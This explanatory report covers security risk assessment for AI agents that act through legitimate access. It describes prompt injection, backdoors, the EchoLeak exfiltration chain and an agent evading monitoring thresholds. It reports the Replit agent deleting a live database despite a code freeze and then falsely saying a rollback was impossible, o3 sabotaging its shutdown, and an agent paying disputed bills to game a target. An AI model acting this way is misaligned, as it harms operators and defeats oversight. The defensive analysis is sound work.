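# Risk assessment for AI agents that act through legitimate access to systems and data

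## AI agents, access rights and risk assessment

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, sort security alerts and pay bills. To do this work, an agent needs access to mailboxes, databases, payment systems and the like. That access is legitimate if the system's owner has granted it and the agent uses it through valid credentials. Assessing an agent's risk means working out what harm it could do with its access and how likely that harm is. Most of the vocabulary comes from two older fields, access control and security risk assessment.

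### The parts of an agent

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes much of the computer-security guidance that American agencies follow. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as consisting of at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding software" that gives the model its tools. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them.

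The model, usually a large language model, takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox on its own. The scaffolding is ordinary software that assembles the model's input, detects requests for tools in its output, runs those tools and adds the results to the model's next input. A request to use a tool, for example to read a file or send an email, is known as a tool call. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) includes a flow diagram of a typical agent in which this cycle can repeat many times within a task. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that the scaffolding feeds back to the model later, so something the agent read on Monday can affect what it does on Tuesday.

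The scaffolding attaches credentials, which are digital keys and tokens, to its tool calls. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 NIST blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns that static keys and simple "bearer" tokens do not prove who holds them, so any person or program that obtains one can use it.

### A procurement agent at work

A hypothetical manufacturing firm with a few hundred suppliers uses a procurement agent that can read supplier email and contracts, edit vendor records (including bank details) and approve payments of up to $10,000. A finance manager approves larger payments. The firm set this threshold instead of asking the manager to approve every payment because, as Fisher and Galluzzo point out, people who face a stream of approval requests soon click "allow" without reading.

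A routine job runs like this:

1. A supplier emails an invoice for $8,400 of pump seals. The scaffolding hands the model the email, the firm's standing instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model asks for the supplier's contract. The scaffolding sends the request with the agent's credential, and the contract store returns the document.
3. The model compares price and quantity with the contract, finds that they match, and asks for the vendor record to get the bank account number.
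4. The model requests a payment of $8,400 to that account. The payment system checks the credential and the limit, then releases the money.
5. The scaffolding stores a note that the agent has paid this invoice, and the agent emails the supplier a confirmation.

Nobody at the firm looked at any of it, and on a normal day nobody needs to.

### Authentication, authorisation and purpose

Authentication establishes who is acting, and authorisation establishes what that account may do. The owner gave the access for a purpose, which in this case is to pay suppliers what the firm owes them.

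In a variation on this example, the email with the invoice also says that the supplier has changed banks, and gives a new account number. The agent updates the vendor record and pays the $8,400. But the supplier never changed banks, and a fraudster wrote the email. The payment passes authentication because the credential is the agent's. It passes authorisation because the agent may edit vendor records and $8,400 is under the limit. Only the payment's purpose is illegitimate, because the firm owed the fraudster nothing, and the payment system has no way to check that.

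Engineers have worked on the first two checks for decades, but firms may still apply them poorly to agents. Fisher and Galluzzo describe people handing agents their own passwords and accounts, so that no one can tell from a log whether the person or the agent acted. They want each agent to have its own identity, bound to the person or system that operates it. The procurement agent has one, so its payments at least appear under its own name.

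Purpose is much less settled. Booth and colleagues asked the public how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone else's behalf. NIST has since released a summary of the replies and still takes comments on its project page, now titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence").

The usual way to limit the damage is least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the permissions its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026 guidance by six cyber agencies from five countries, emphasises this rule. One of its scenarios resembles the example here. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises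 a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all that access, which is enough to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

By that standard, the invented firm has done some things right. It has capped payments and given the agent read-only access to contracts. Write access to bank details is harder to defend, because the agent could pay nearly every invoice without it. The agencies would probably object to the whole arrangement, since they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

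Least privilege also has limits. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can set it for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Even a perfect set of permissions could not separate the honest $8,400 payment from the fraudulent one, because both need the same permission.

### How a conventional risk assessment works

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which practitioners know as SP 800-30, sets out the conventional method. NIST wrote it for US federal agencies and encourages private firms to use it too. Its main terms are these:

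- A threat is any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through an information system, by way of unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service.
- A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit. It may lie in the system itself, or in the procedures and internal controls around it.
- Likelihood has two components: the chance that the event starts, and the chance that it does harm once it has started.
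- Impact is the size of the harm.
- Risk is a function of likelihood and impact.
- Safeguards, which NIST calls security controls, reduce the risk. Residual risk is the portion that remains after an organisation has applied them.

An assessment has four steps. The organisation prepares by fixing the purpose, scope, assumptions and sources of information, then conducts the assessment, communicates the results and keeps them up to date. Conducting it means identifying threat sources and the events they could cause, finding vulnerabilities, estimating likelihood and impact, and combining these into a level of risk. NIST prescribes no formula for combining them but offers a sample matrix, which grades likelihood, impact and risk on five levels from very low to very high. When likelihood is high or very high, the risk takes the same grade as the impact. At moderate likelihood, a very high impact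 makes a high risk, a high impact makes a moderate risk, and lower impacts keep their grade. At low likelihood, the risk is moderate only if the impact is very high, and at very low likelihood it is never above low.

In the forged bank details example, the threat source is an outside criminal, and the vulnerability is that the agent accepts a new account number based on an email. If the assessor rates the chance of an attempt as high and the chance that an attempt does harm as moderate, a second NIST sample table gives a moderate overall likelihood. Losing $8,400 would be minor for this firm, so the impact is low, and the matrix gives a low risk.

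But the false account number stays in the vendor record, so every later payment to that supplier also goes to the criminal until the real supplier complains. Thirty such payments come to $252,000, which the assessor might well call a moderate impact, and that would raise the risk to moderate. The two ratings differ only because the assessor chose a different end point for the event. NIST advises assessors to write scenarios that cover whole sequences of events, partly because attackers can exploit some weaknesses only after exploiting others.

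As a safeguard, the firm now has a clerk phone the supplier on the number already on file before any change to bank details. If an attempt then has a very low chance of causing harm, the overall likelihood and the residual risk both fall to low.

The matrix can look more precise than it is. NIST cautions that risk assessments are often not precise instruments, and that assessors assign the "likelihood" score from evidence, experience and judgement, not from a statistical model. The result also goes out of date as systems and threats change. For an agent, a new tool or a new version of the model would be reason enough to reassess the risk.

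### Insider risk

NIST's sample list of threat sources includes trusted and privileged insiders who act as adversaries, and users and administrators who make mistakes in their everyday work. Security professionals treat the risk from such people as a separate field, called insider risk. The US Department of Commerce defines it as the risk that insiders will use their authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. *Defining Insider Threats*, by the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency, CISA, gives a more general definition that covers harm to any organisation through malicious, complacent or unintentional acts.

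Those definitions were written with human beings in mind, but Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer argue that they need not be limited to people. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, they describe an insider as a person who is given access to things of value and betrays that trust by exploiting the access, or intending to, for unauthorised purposes. They write that the definition also works for AIs if "person" is replaced with "entity".

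Martin and Mercer base their case on similarities between people and AI systems. Both show bias, get facts wrong and vary in trustworthiness, and outsiders can manipulate both. Nobody can predict an AI's behaviour from its code, just as a personnel officer can't predict an employee's behaviour from first principles. Martin and Mercer also see differences. Most AI systems can do little physical damage directly, at least for now, but they expect AI systems to be better than people at escaping detection, because they take in more information and spot more patterns in it. This last point is a forecast, though they can cite research in which existing models acted deceptively while hiding their aims.

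The substitution works well for access, because a payment system doesn't check whether a clerk or an agent holds the credential, or why the payment is being made. It works less well for betrayal, because an agent or a tired clerk who misreads an invoice has betrayed no one. The American definitions avoid this problem by counting unwitting harm. On that broader reading, insider risk is the risk that someone or something trusted with access causes harm by using it, deliberately or not. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners make a similar point about attacks, warning that an intruder can use a compromised agent as an insider that has legitimate access and appears to be working normally.

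Organisations vet people before trusting them and monitor them afterwards, and Martin and Mercer also think the same principles would apply to AI. For an agent, that would mean testing before launch and monitoring in use. The approach is sensible, but they acknowledge that many personnel security practices have little solid evidence behind them, and that the early warning signs of an AI insider are even harder to know than those of a human one.

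### Where the harm can start

In its 2026 request for information, NIST names three sources of risk that come from having a machine-learning model inside an agent system. It sets aside flaws that agents share with all software, such as a faulty login mechanism.

One is hostile data, which a model can encounter in training or in use. In training, the threat is data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material the model learns from. In use, the main form is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. This is possible because the model receives the firm's instructions and the supplier's email as one run of text, with no reliable barrier between instructions and information. The forged email about the new bank contained false information that might also have fooled a clerk. An attacker could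 instead add a line to the small print of an invoice ordering the agent to skip the contract check and pay at once, which a clerk would find bizarre. Security engineers call an agent manipulated in this way a confused deputy, a trusted program whose authority is misused by someone who lacks that authority.

NIST's next source is the planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately built into a model. A backdoored procurement agent might handle every invoice correctly except those with a certain reference code, which it pays without checking. Tests that don't include the code would not reveal the backdoor.

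The remaining source of risk is harmful behaviour by a model that no attacker has compromised. One example is specification gaming, in which the model satisfies the literal wording of its goal but defeats its purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that must maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates because they require restarts. Similarly, a procurement agent told to keep overdue invoices at zero could pay invoices that the firm disputes.

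Risk assessments should also cover ordinary error, such as an agent confusing two suppliers with similar names. NIST's wording about uncompromised models is broad enough to include such mistakes, but its examples are gaming and misaligned objectives, and an agent can confuse two suppliers without having a wrong objective. The cyber agencies treat accuracy as a separate risk because language models often make mistakes and tend to fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible inventions.

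NIST's three sources do not cover misuse by an authorised user, because the model does what its user wants. In the agencies' scenario, an insider tells a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, and it installs the patch and deletes the logs. At the invented firm, a buyer could ask the procurement agent to pay a cousin's company $27,000 in three instalments of $9,000, each under the limit.

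An assessor has to know the source of a risk to estimate its likelihood. For criminals and dishonest employees, NIST's 2012 method uses capability, intent and targeting. For accidents, it uses historical evidence and other data, but a firm that deployed its agent last month has very little history. Neither approach fits well when a model exploits loopholes in its instructions, because there is no adversary to profile and one version's record may not hold for the next.

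## Why conventional risk models miss harm done with valid access

NIST's 2012 risk assessment method can describe an agent that does harm with its own credentials, because its definitions cover insiders, accidents and weak procedures. But security teams have spent decades dealing with intruders and faulty software, and their tools and habits are based on assumptions from that work. Several of these assumptions are wrong when the account belongs to an AI agent.

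### Harm without a break-in

Conventional monitoring looks for unauthorized access, such as the use of a stolen password or an account trying to open files outside its permissions. US federal law partly shares this focus. Its definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events that endanger information or information systems "without lawful authority", but also violations of law, security policy or acceptable-use policy.

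The forged bank details would count as an incident, since fraud is a crime. But suppose the procurement agent, told to keep overdue invoices at zero, pays a $6,000 bill that the firm disputes. The agent had authority to pay, nobody broke the law, and the firm had no written policy on disputed bills, so this may not be an incident under the legal definition. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a paper from the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, summarises more than 80 replies to NIST's request for information. It reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both consider the existing definitions a poor fit for an authorised agent that causes harm.

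In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) introduced the term "SI control incident" for such cases in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The term means an event in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies or controls. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. The document's examples include unauthorised financial transactions.

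Paying the disputed bill could therefore be a control incident, if the firm can show that it had an implicit rule against doing so. If a planted instruction caused the same payment, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, and it would be a cybersecurity incident. So the firm has to know why the agent paid before it can classify the incident, but at first it may know only that the payment was made.

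NIST is dividing its own work along similar lines. Its *AI Incident Management*, slides for a workshop in May 2026, proposes one workstream for attacks on AI systems and another for misuse and malfunction. The guidance is still to come. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, lists an update to the agency's main incident-response guide as future work.

### Weaknesses that no patch removes

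In ordinary software, a vulnerability is usually a specific mistake. A scanner finds it, the vendor patches it, and the assessor closes the entry in the risk register. A patch doesn't eliminate prompt injection in the same way, because an agent that handles supplier emails has to read them to do its job, and reading them exposes it to any instructions an attacker has put in them.

In the Future of Life Institute's *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) points out that a hostile input can transform an agent's behaviour with no change to the underlying code. Mallah's claim that prompt injection "has no analog in conventional security" goes too far, because SQL injection works in a similar way. An attacker types database commands into a website form that expects a name or an address, and the database runs them. Programmers have a dependable defence against SQL injection, which is to send commands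 and data separately, but nobody has an equally dependable way to separate them inside a language model.

Developers train models to refuse planted instructions, but according to Wallsten and Oh Lam, two of the replies to NIST cite attacks that adapted to such defences and got past them more than 90% of the time. Several companies therefore want at least one deterministic layer outside the model, meaning a rule in ordinary code that always gives the same answer to the same request. The invented firm's $10,000 limit is one such rule. It holds even if the model follows instructions planted in an email, but it doesn't prevent losses up to that amount.

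### Software that does not repeat itself

A tester who runs the same invoice through a conventional payment program twice can expect the same result, but an agent may act differently even when given identical prompts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners attribute this to partly random model output, variation in the surrounding text, and changes in the environment. They also warn that models may behave differently during evaluation.

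A passed test therefore covers only a sample of the agent's behavior. Suppose the procurement agent mishandles one in 200 foreign-currency invoices. A tester who tries 50 of them has about a 78% chance of seeing no error. If the firm receives 200 such invoices a month, it can expect one mistake a month from an agent that passed.

Assessors normally tie a test result to a particular software release and repeat the test when the release changes. This helps less with agents, because an agent's memory and data sources can change its behaviour while the model and scaffolding stay the same.

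### Permissions that go stale

Many organisations review an account's permissions when they create it and perhaps once a year afterwards. Similarly, some software checks authorisation at start-up and then reuses the result.

A scenario in the joint guidance shows both problems. An organisation with an agent that sorts customer-support tickets and looks up account information adds a third-party scheduling component without a thorough review and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent, still relying on the remembered authorisation, performs sensitive account-management functions that should need a fresh check every time. Poor separation between systems then lets the attacker reach the billing and refund agents.

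The agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, and a central service that checks authorisation again for each request. Both would have helped here. But an existing permission can also become dangerous when an agent is given a new one. If the procurement agent had at first only drafted replies to suppliers, its access to their email would have been fairly harmless. Once the firm added payment rights, every incoming email would have become a possible way to move money. An assessor who looked only at the payment rights would miss that the email access had become riskier.

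### Users who are slow and afraid

Approval limits and daily reconciliations were developed when people entered payments. A dishonest clerk can enter only so many fraudulent payments in an hour and risks dismissal or prison with each one. An agent can work much faster and doesn't face those risks.

If the procurement agent can make 60 payments before anyone reconciles the accounts, a limit of $10,000 per payment allows a loss of up to $600,000. The firm would also need a limit on the total.

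Mallah calls monitoring that can only alert a human "structurally inadequate" for agents that act faster than people respond, and wants monitors for higher-risk deployments to be able to shut an agent down. This is reasonable where an agent can move money in seconds. But a false alarm would also stop legitimate payments, so a firm would have to decide how many late payments it can accept.

### The confused deputy

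Trusted programs misused their authority before AI agents existed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. A customer could name a file for the compiler's optional debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in the directory where it was installed, so that it could update a file of statistics on which language features customers used. The system's billing file was also in that directory, where customers had no permission to write.

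Then a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging text. Nobody had stolen a password, and the access check had worked as designed.

Lecture slides from UT Austin trace the confusion to the compiler's two sources of authority. The customer gave it permission to write in the customer's directory, and the administrator gave it permission to write to the billing file. When it asked to open a file, the operating system could not tell which authority it was using. Engineers call this standing power ambient authority. A program only has to name a resource, and the system checks the program's identity.

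The episode convinced Hardy that computers needed capabilities. A capability is a handle that identifies one resource and carries the permission to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have given the compiler a handle to the debugging file instead of a name. The customer could not have passed on a handle to the billing file because they had no way to obtain one.

The procurement agent is much like the compiler. It edits vendor records on the firm's authority, but at the request of whoever wrote the email. A capability-style design might have the finance system issue a single-use permission for each approved invoice, valid only for the invoiced amount and the account already on file. An agent fooled by a forged email could not then pay the forger.

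But somebody still has to approve the invoices, and if the agent does that too, an attacker can target the approval instead. In the 1988 case, the compiler's confusion came from a single file name that a programmer could point to. An agent's request may draw on the firm's instructions, three emails, a contract and a note in its memory, and it can be impossible to tell on whose behalf the agent is acting. Mallah considers this tangle of users, developers, platforms, agents and sub-agents one of the main gaps in NIST's existing frameworks.

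### Five categories of risk and a clean log

The joint guidance sorts the security risks of agents into five categories. The examples in the right-hand column come from the invented firm.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Excessive access, and stolen or faked agent identities | The agent can rewrite bank details, which it seldom needs to do |
| Design and configuration | Unvetted components, outdated permission checks, weak separation between systems | A currency-conversion tool runs with the agent's payment rights |
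| Behaviour | Loopholes, misread instructions, deception and manipulation | The agent pays disputed bills to clear the overdue list |
| Structural | Failures that spread through connected agents, tools and data | A stock-control agent reorders parts because the procurement agent recorded a wrong delivery date |
| Accountability | Opaque decisions, scattered logs, inaccurate output | Nobody can work out which email led to a payment |

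The categories overlap, so they work better as a checklist than as a way of counting risks. The agencies put their own procurement scenario under privilege, for example, although much of its interest lies in the logs. Set out in order, with what a conventional control would pick up at each point, it goes like this:

1. To reduce friction, an organisation gives its procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An access review would find only permissions that someone had deliberately granted.
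2. The organisation evaluates those permissions at launch and not again.
3. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and act on it without checking. No permission changes, so there is nothing for a reviewer to approve.
4. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow. This is an ordinary break-in, and conventional detection has its best chance here. But a team that rated the tool as low-risk is probably not watching it closely.
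5. Through carefully crafted requests, the attacker gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which a normal user could not do. The access checks pass because the permissions are the agent's own.
6. The audit log records each action under the agent's trusted identity. The entries look legitimate, and detection comes late.

In this scenario, every log entry is accurate because the agent did approve those payments, but the log doesn't record who induced it to. Reviewers may miss the harm because they tend to treat a log without violations as evidence of good conduct. Tools that look for unusual behaviour may not help much either, because approving payments and editing contracts are routine tasks for this agent.

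Better records would shorten the delay. The agencies advise operators to log which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, and to keep agents from writing to the logs. Mallah asks for tamper-evident logs of the full sequence of plans and tool calls, since a record of final outputs omits what led to them. But the agencies acknowledge that long chains of reasoning make such logs very large and often repetitive, so it is hard to extract anything meaningful from them.

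The scenario is hypothetical, and the agencies give no figure for how long detection would take. Several of its causes are also long-standing security problems. If the organisation had followed existing advice on least privilege and regular reviews, the attacker would have gained far less access. The scenario is therefore less relevant to an agent that holds only the permissions it needs.

### When every step is permitted

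An access check usually evaluates one request at a time, looking at the account, the action and the resource, and returns yes or no. If the answer is yes at every step, the whole task goes through, even though harm can depend on the sequence of requests.

Whether permitted actions cause harm sometimes depends on their total, as with the $27,000 that a buyer could send to a cousin's company in three instalments. It can also depend on where information goes. The procurement agent is allowed to read supplier A's contract, which contains a confidential price, and to email supplier B. If it reveals A's price to B to get a better deal, the firm has broken a promise to A. Neither permission was excessive, since the agent needs to read contracts and write to suppliers.

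In other cases, the decisive fact is not recorded in the computer system. A manager may have agreed by phone to hold back a payment, but the agent has only the invoice and the contract, with no note of the call, so it pays on time.

Dividing work among several agents makes the cause of an error harder to find. In the agencies' accountability scenario, planning, retrieval and execution agents, each acting within a limited scope, together approve payments or update records, and the result is wrong. No single agent makes the whole decision, so investigators struggle to say which component or design choice caused the error.

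Mallah takes the argument further with the idea of a "synthetic insider threat". An agent with misaligned objectives could gradually gather data, credentials and influence using only permitted actions. It might also work out how the organisation monitors it and stay below the thresholds, using the same abilities that make it good at complicated office work. This is an argument about what capable agents could do in principle, and it doesn't establish how often they would. Mallah recommends treating the accumulation itself as a warning sign. That signal would be noisy, because a procurement agent that has worked well for a year will also have accumulated a lot of knowledge about suppliers.

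Conventional controls can catch a harmful sequence of actions when the pattern is known in advance. Banks, for instance, have long looked for customers who split cash deposits to stay below a reporting threshold. But an agent with 12 tools can make about 62 billion different sequences of calls in a ten-step task. Most of those sequences are pointless or harmless, but nobody can write a rule for each harmful one.

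### How far the comparison with human insiders goes

Insider-risk programmes avoid some of these mistakes because they start from the fact that trusted people can do harm with valid access. Martin and Mercer's RUSI commentary lists foundations such as governance in addition to vetting and monitoring. These foundations also apply to agents. For example, a firm can make a named manager responsible for each agent.

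Separation of duties, the rule that no one person should control every step of a sensitive transaction, also applies to agents. The agent at the invented firm could originally change a supplier's bank details and then pay the new account, a combination of powers that most auditors would not allow a clerk to have. The joint guidance recommends separate roles for agents that coordinate, read and act. It also suggests requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from several agents and a human when the stakes are high.

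The rule is less effective when the second approver is a copy of the first. If two reviewers each miss 5% of forged invoices and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.25%. Two agents built on the same model may well miss the same forgeries, which would keep the figure close to 5%. They can fail together without any coordination, whereas two dishonest employees would have to find each other and agree on a plan. Mallah makes a related objection to having one AI system supervise another, and wants deterministic controls to come first. The firm's phone call to the supplier is a better second check than another agent, because a forged email doesn't affect who answers the phone.

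Motive is a weaker guide to risk with an agent than with an employee. Investigators can ask whether an employee has debts or a grievance, and colleagues may notice a change in behavior. An agent has, in Mallah's words, "no social presence whose anomalies colleagues might notice". A planted instruction can also make it harmful suddenly, without any history of resentment.

Deterrence hardly carries over to AI agents. The threat of dismissal works on people because they care about their income and reputation. Mallah cites tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism. If those results are any guide, threatening an agent with shutdown could lead it to evade the threat instead of obeying. The people who configure and supervise the agent can still lose their jobs, so deterrence has some effect on them.

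Agents are easier to vet than employees in some ways and harder in others. A firm can test an agent on thousands of staged invoices, including frauds it would never arrange for a job applicant, and can repeat the test at any time. But the results may no longer hold after the vendor updates the model, whereas a new employee remains the same person after the background check. Some models can also detect tests, so Mallah wants evaluators to observe agents covertly over long periods under realistic conditions.

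AI agents can be identical copies of one another, which has no real parallel among employees. Suppose 1,000 firms each run a procurement agent that has a 1% chance per year of losing $50,000. The expected loss across all the firms is $500,000 a year. If the failures are independent, about ten firms lose money in a typical year, and a year with more than 30 losses is extremely unlikely. If all the agents share one model and one weakness, no firm loses money in most years, but about once a century all 1,000 do, for a total loss of $50 million. Each firm's expected loss is the same in both cases, but an insurer or a regulator would see a much greater risk of a large total loss in the second.

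### Extending old frameworks or writing new methods

The six cyber agencies want organisations to deal with agents inside their existing security frameworks. They argue that AI systems are IT systems because they run on ordinary hardware and software, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats. A separate discipline for AI would also divide responsibility for incidents that involve both AI and conventional systems. If an attacker breaks into a conventional tool and uses it to manipulate an agent, as in the procurement scenario, separate teams following separate rules could each miss part of the attack.

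Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the most common position among those who replied to NIST was to extend current frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, several trade associations and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, all took this position. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the technology association TechNet and two banking groups asked NIST to put its agent guidance into existing publications such as the Risk Management Framework. Many of these organisations sell AI products or would have to comply with the rules, so the number who favour this approach is weak evidence that it works. There is still a good practical reason to prefer it, because companies already have staff, audits and contracts built around these frameworks and can add a requirement to them much sooner than they could adopt a new system.

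Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* that agent architectures change core assumptions of security. The paper is a version of the reply from the AI company Perplexity and draws on the company's experience with agents that serve millions of users. Mallah identifies three gaps in the existing frameworks. They assume a bounded attack surface and predictable output, they do not settle whose instructions an agent should follow, and they ignore failures that arise among many agents. Mallah's best argument is that a framework that certifies each component separately may approve a system whose components are harmful in combination. On this view, a familiar checklist could be worse than none, because people would believe the result.

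The two positions overlap. Mallah also asks NIST to extend existing frameworks, though further than the agencies propose. The agencies acknowledge that governance designed for people does not always suit agents and that analysing components one by one is insufficient. They recommend system-theoretic analysis, which looks at how the parts interact. They also describe current methods for evaluating agents as sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly realistic.

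Least privilege, expiring credentials and separation of duties were sound rules before agents existed, and the scenarios above give no reason to replace them. But the old methods of estimating likelihood have little evidence to work from when a recently updated agent misbehaves without an attacker. The evidence so far favours extending the existing controls and developing new ways to test and measure.

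Wallsten and Oh Lam expect that even a voluntary NIST standard would become a benchmark in negligence lawsuits, government purchasing and insurance. A standard built around one company's method of identifying agents could give that company a lasting advantage. ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST that guidance written for the largest firms might shut out small ones.

### NIST's control overlays

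NIST is extending its framework mainly through a set of overlays for SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system by selecting controls, changing their settings or wording, and adding advice. The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAIS). It became Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) in October 2026, because an executive order had required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

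NIST has not published even a draft overlay for agents, according to its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026. The page lists five proposed use cases, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. The only documents available are a concept paper from August 2025 and a January 2026 annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, such as a program that forecasts equipment failures.

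The timetable in NIST's workshop outline (2026) puts the agent overlay last in the series, after those for predictive AI, generative AI and AI developers. NIST intended to issue drafts of the introductory volume and the predictive AI overlay by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June), but neither was on the project page in October. It planned to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

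The predictive AI outline shows what an agent overlay might look like. NIST keeps the least-privilege requirement and adds an explanation that the minimum set of access rights should cover models and data pipelines as well as users and services. The series assumes that an organisation already has a risk-management process and NIST's standard controls for moderate-impact systems. A large bank would easily meet that condition, but a manufacturer with a few hundred suppliers might not.

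NIST chooses controls that would counter each attack in its published taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition of the taxonomy that focuses on attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December. The new edition should make an eventual agent overlay more useful against prompt injection. But a method that starts from attacks has no obvious place for an agent that pays a disputed bill when nobody has attacked it, so NIST would have to find controls for that case in another way.

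## What recorded incidents show

The scenarios so far are hypothetical, but there have also been several real incidents. Microsoft's Copilot, Replit's coding agent and an in-house agent at Meta all caused harm, or could have, through access that someone had given them. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face differed because nobody had given OpenAI's models access to Hugging Face's systems.

### EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

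Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office software. It answers an employee's questions by searching whatever that employee can open. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it can reach data including chat histories, Teams conversations and stored documents. It also reads the employee's email, including email from strangers.

In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that a stranger could exploit this combination with a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's findings. The email contains instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary business request to get past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions. The instructions take effect when the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Copilot then follows the instructions and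 puts confidential details into its answer, in a form that makes the employee's own software send them to the attacker. The employee doesn't have to click on anything and sees, at most, what looks like a broken image.

Microsoft says EchoLeak affected none of its customers. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence of attacks on any of them, although the default settings had left most organisations exposed. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production AI system, but the only known attack was a demonstration by Aim's researchers.

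Aim found the Copilot flaw through deliberate research, not monitoring. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Aim spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot to look for a flaw of this kind. Microsoft then took five months to resolve it, partly because its first fix, in April, was incomplete.

An assessor with a checklist would probably have approved Copilot, because Microsoft filtered incoming instructions and outgoing links and had a list of approved web domains. The attack got past each of these controls in turn. Only a test of the whole chain by someone trying to break it would have shown that this was possible, and few customers could have run one. But a customer could have worked out that the same program read strangers' email and confidential files together, which Reddy and Gujral class as a breach of least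 privilege.

The invented firm's procurement agent has the same combination, and an attacker could get data out of it more directly. Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attack needed an indirect route. The procurement agent writes to suppliers every day, so an attacker would only have to plant an instruction telling it to reply with a competitor's prices.

### Replit and the deleted database

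Replit sells a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live database.

The agent could do this because Replit apps then used one database for both development and live data, which SaaStr admits its team had never suspected. Lemkin had declared a code freeze (a ban on changes) and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the model's input, and the database kept accepting the agent's commands. SaaStr says that Replit's architecture had no way to enforce a freeze.

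Lemkin discovered the deletion himself, apparently on the day it happened. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* recounts that the agent confirmed the deletion when he asked, and said that records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies were lost. The agent also told him, falsely, that a rollback would not work. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, so the incident caused disruption and a bad scare but no permanent loss.

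Press coverage emphasized the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". The agent, a language model, produced that explanation when a user demanded one, and it was also wrong about the rollback. Its statements are poor evidence of what happened and even weaker evidence of why, so an investigator would need the command logs. Lemkin later told Fortune that he would now challenge such statements instead of relying on them.

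This was the easiest of these incidents to prevent. Checking which databases the agent could write to would have revealed the shared one, and a trial restore would have shown that the rollback worked. By day eight, according to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin was complaining of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", so there was a week of evidence against assuming that the agent would respect the freeze. Replit responded within days: it began separating development and live databases automatically, a restriction that works whether or not the model follows instructions.

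A similar case followed in March 2026. *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes what happened when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was helping to move a website to a new server. The agent ran destructive commands in Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure, and deleted the live systems and their backups. Backups give little protection if the agent can delete them too, so the invented firm should check whether its agent's write access to vendor records extends to the backups.

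### Bad advice at Meta

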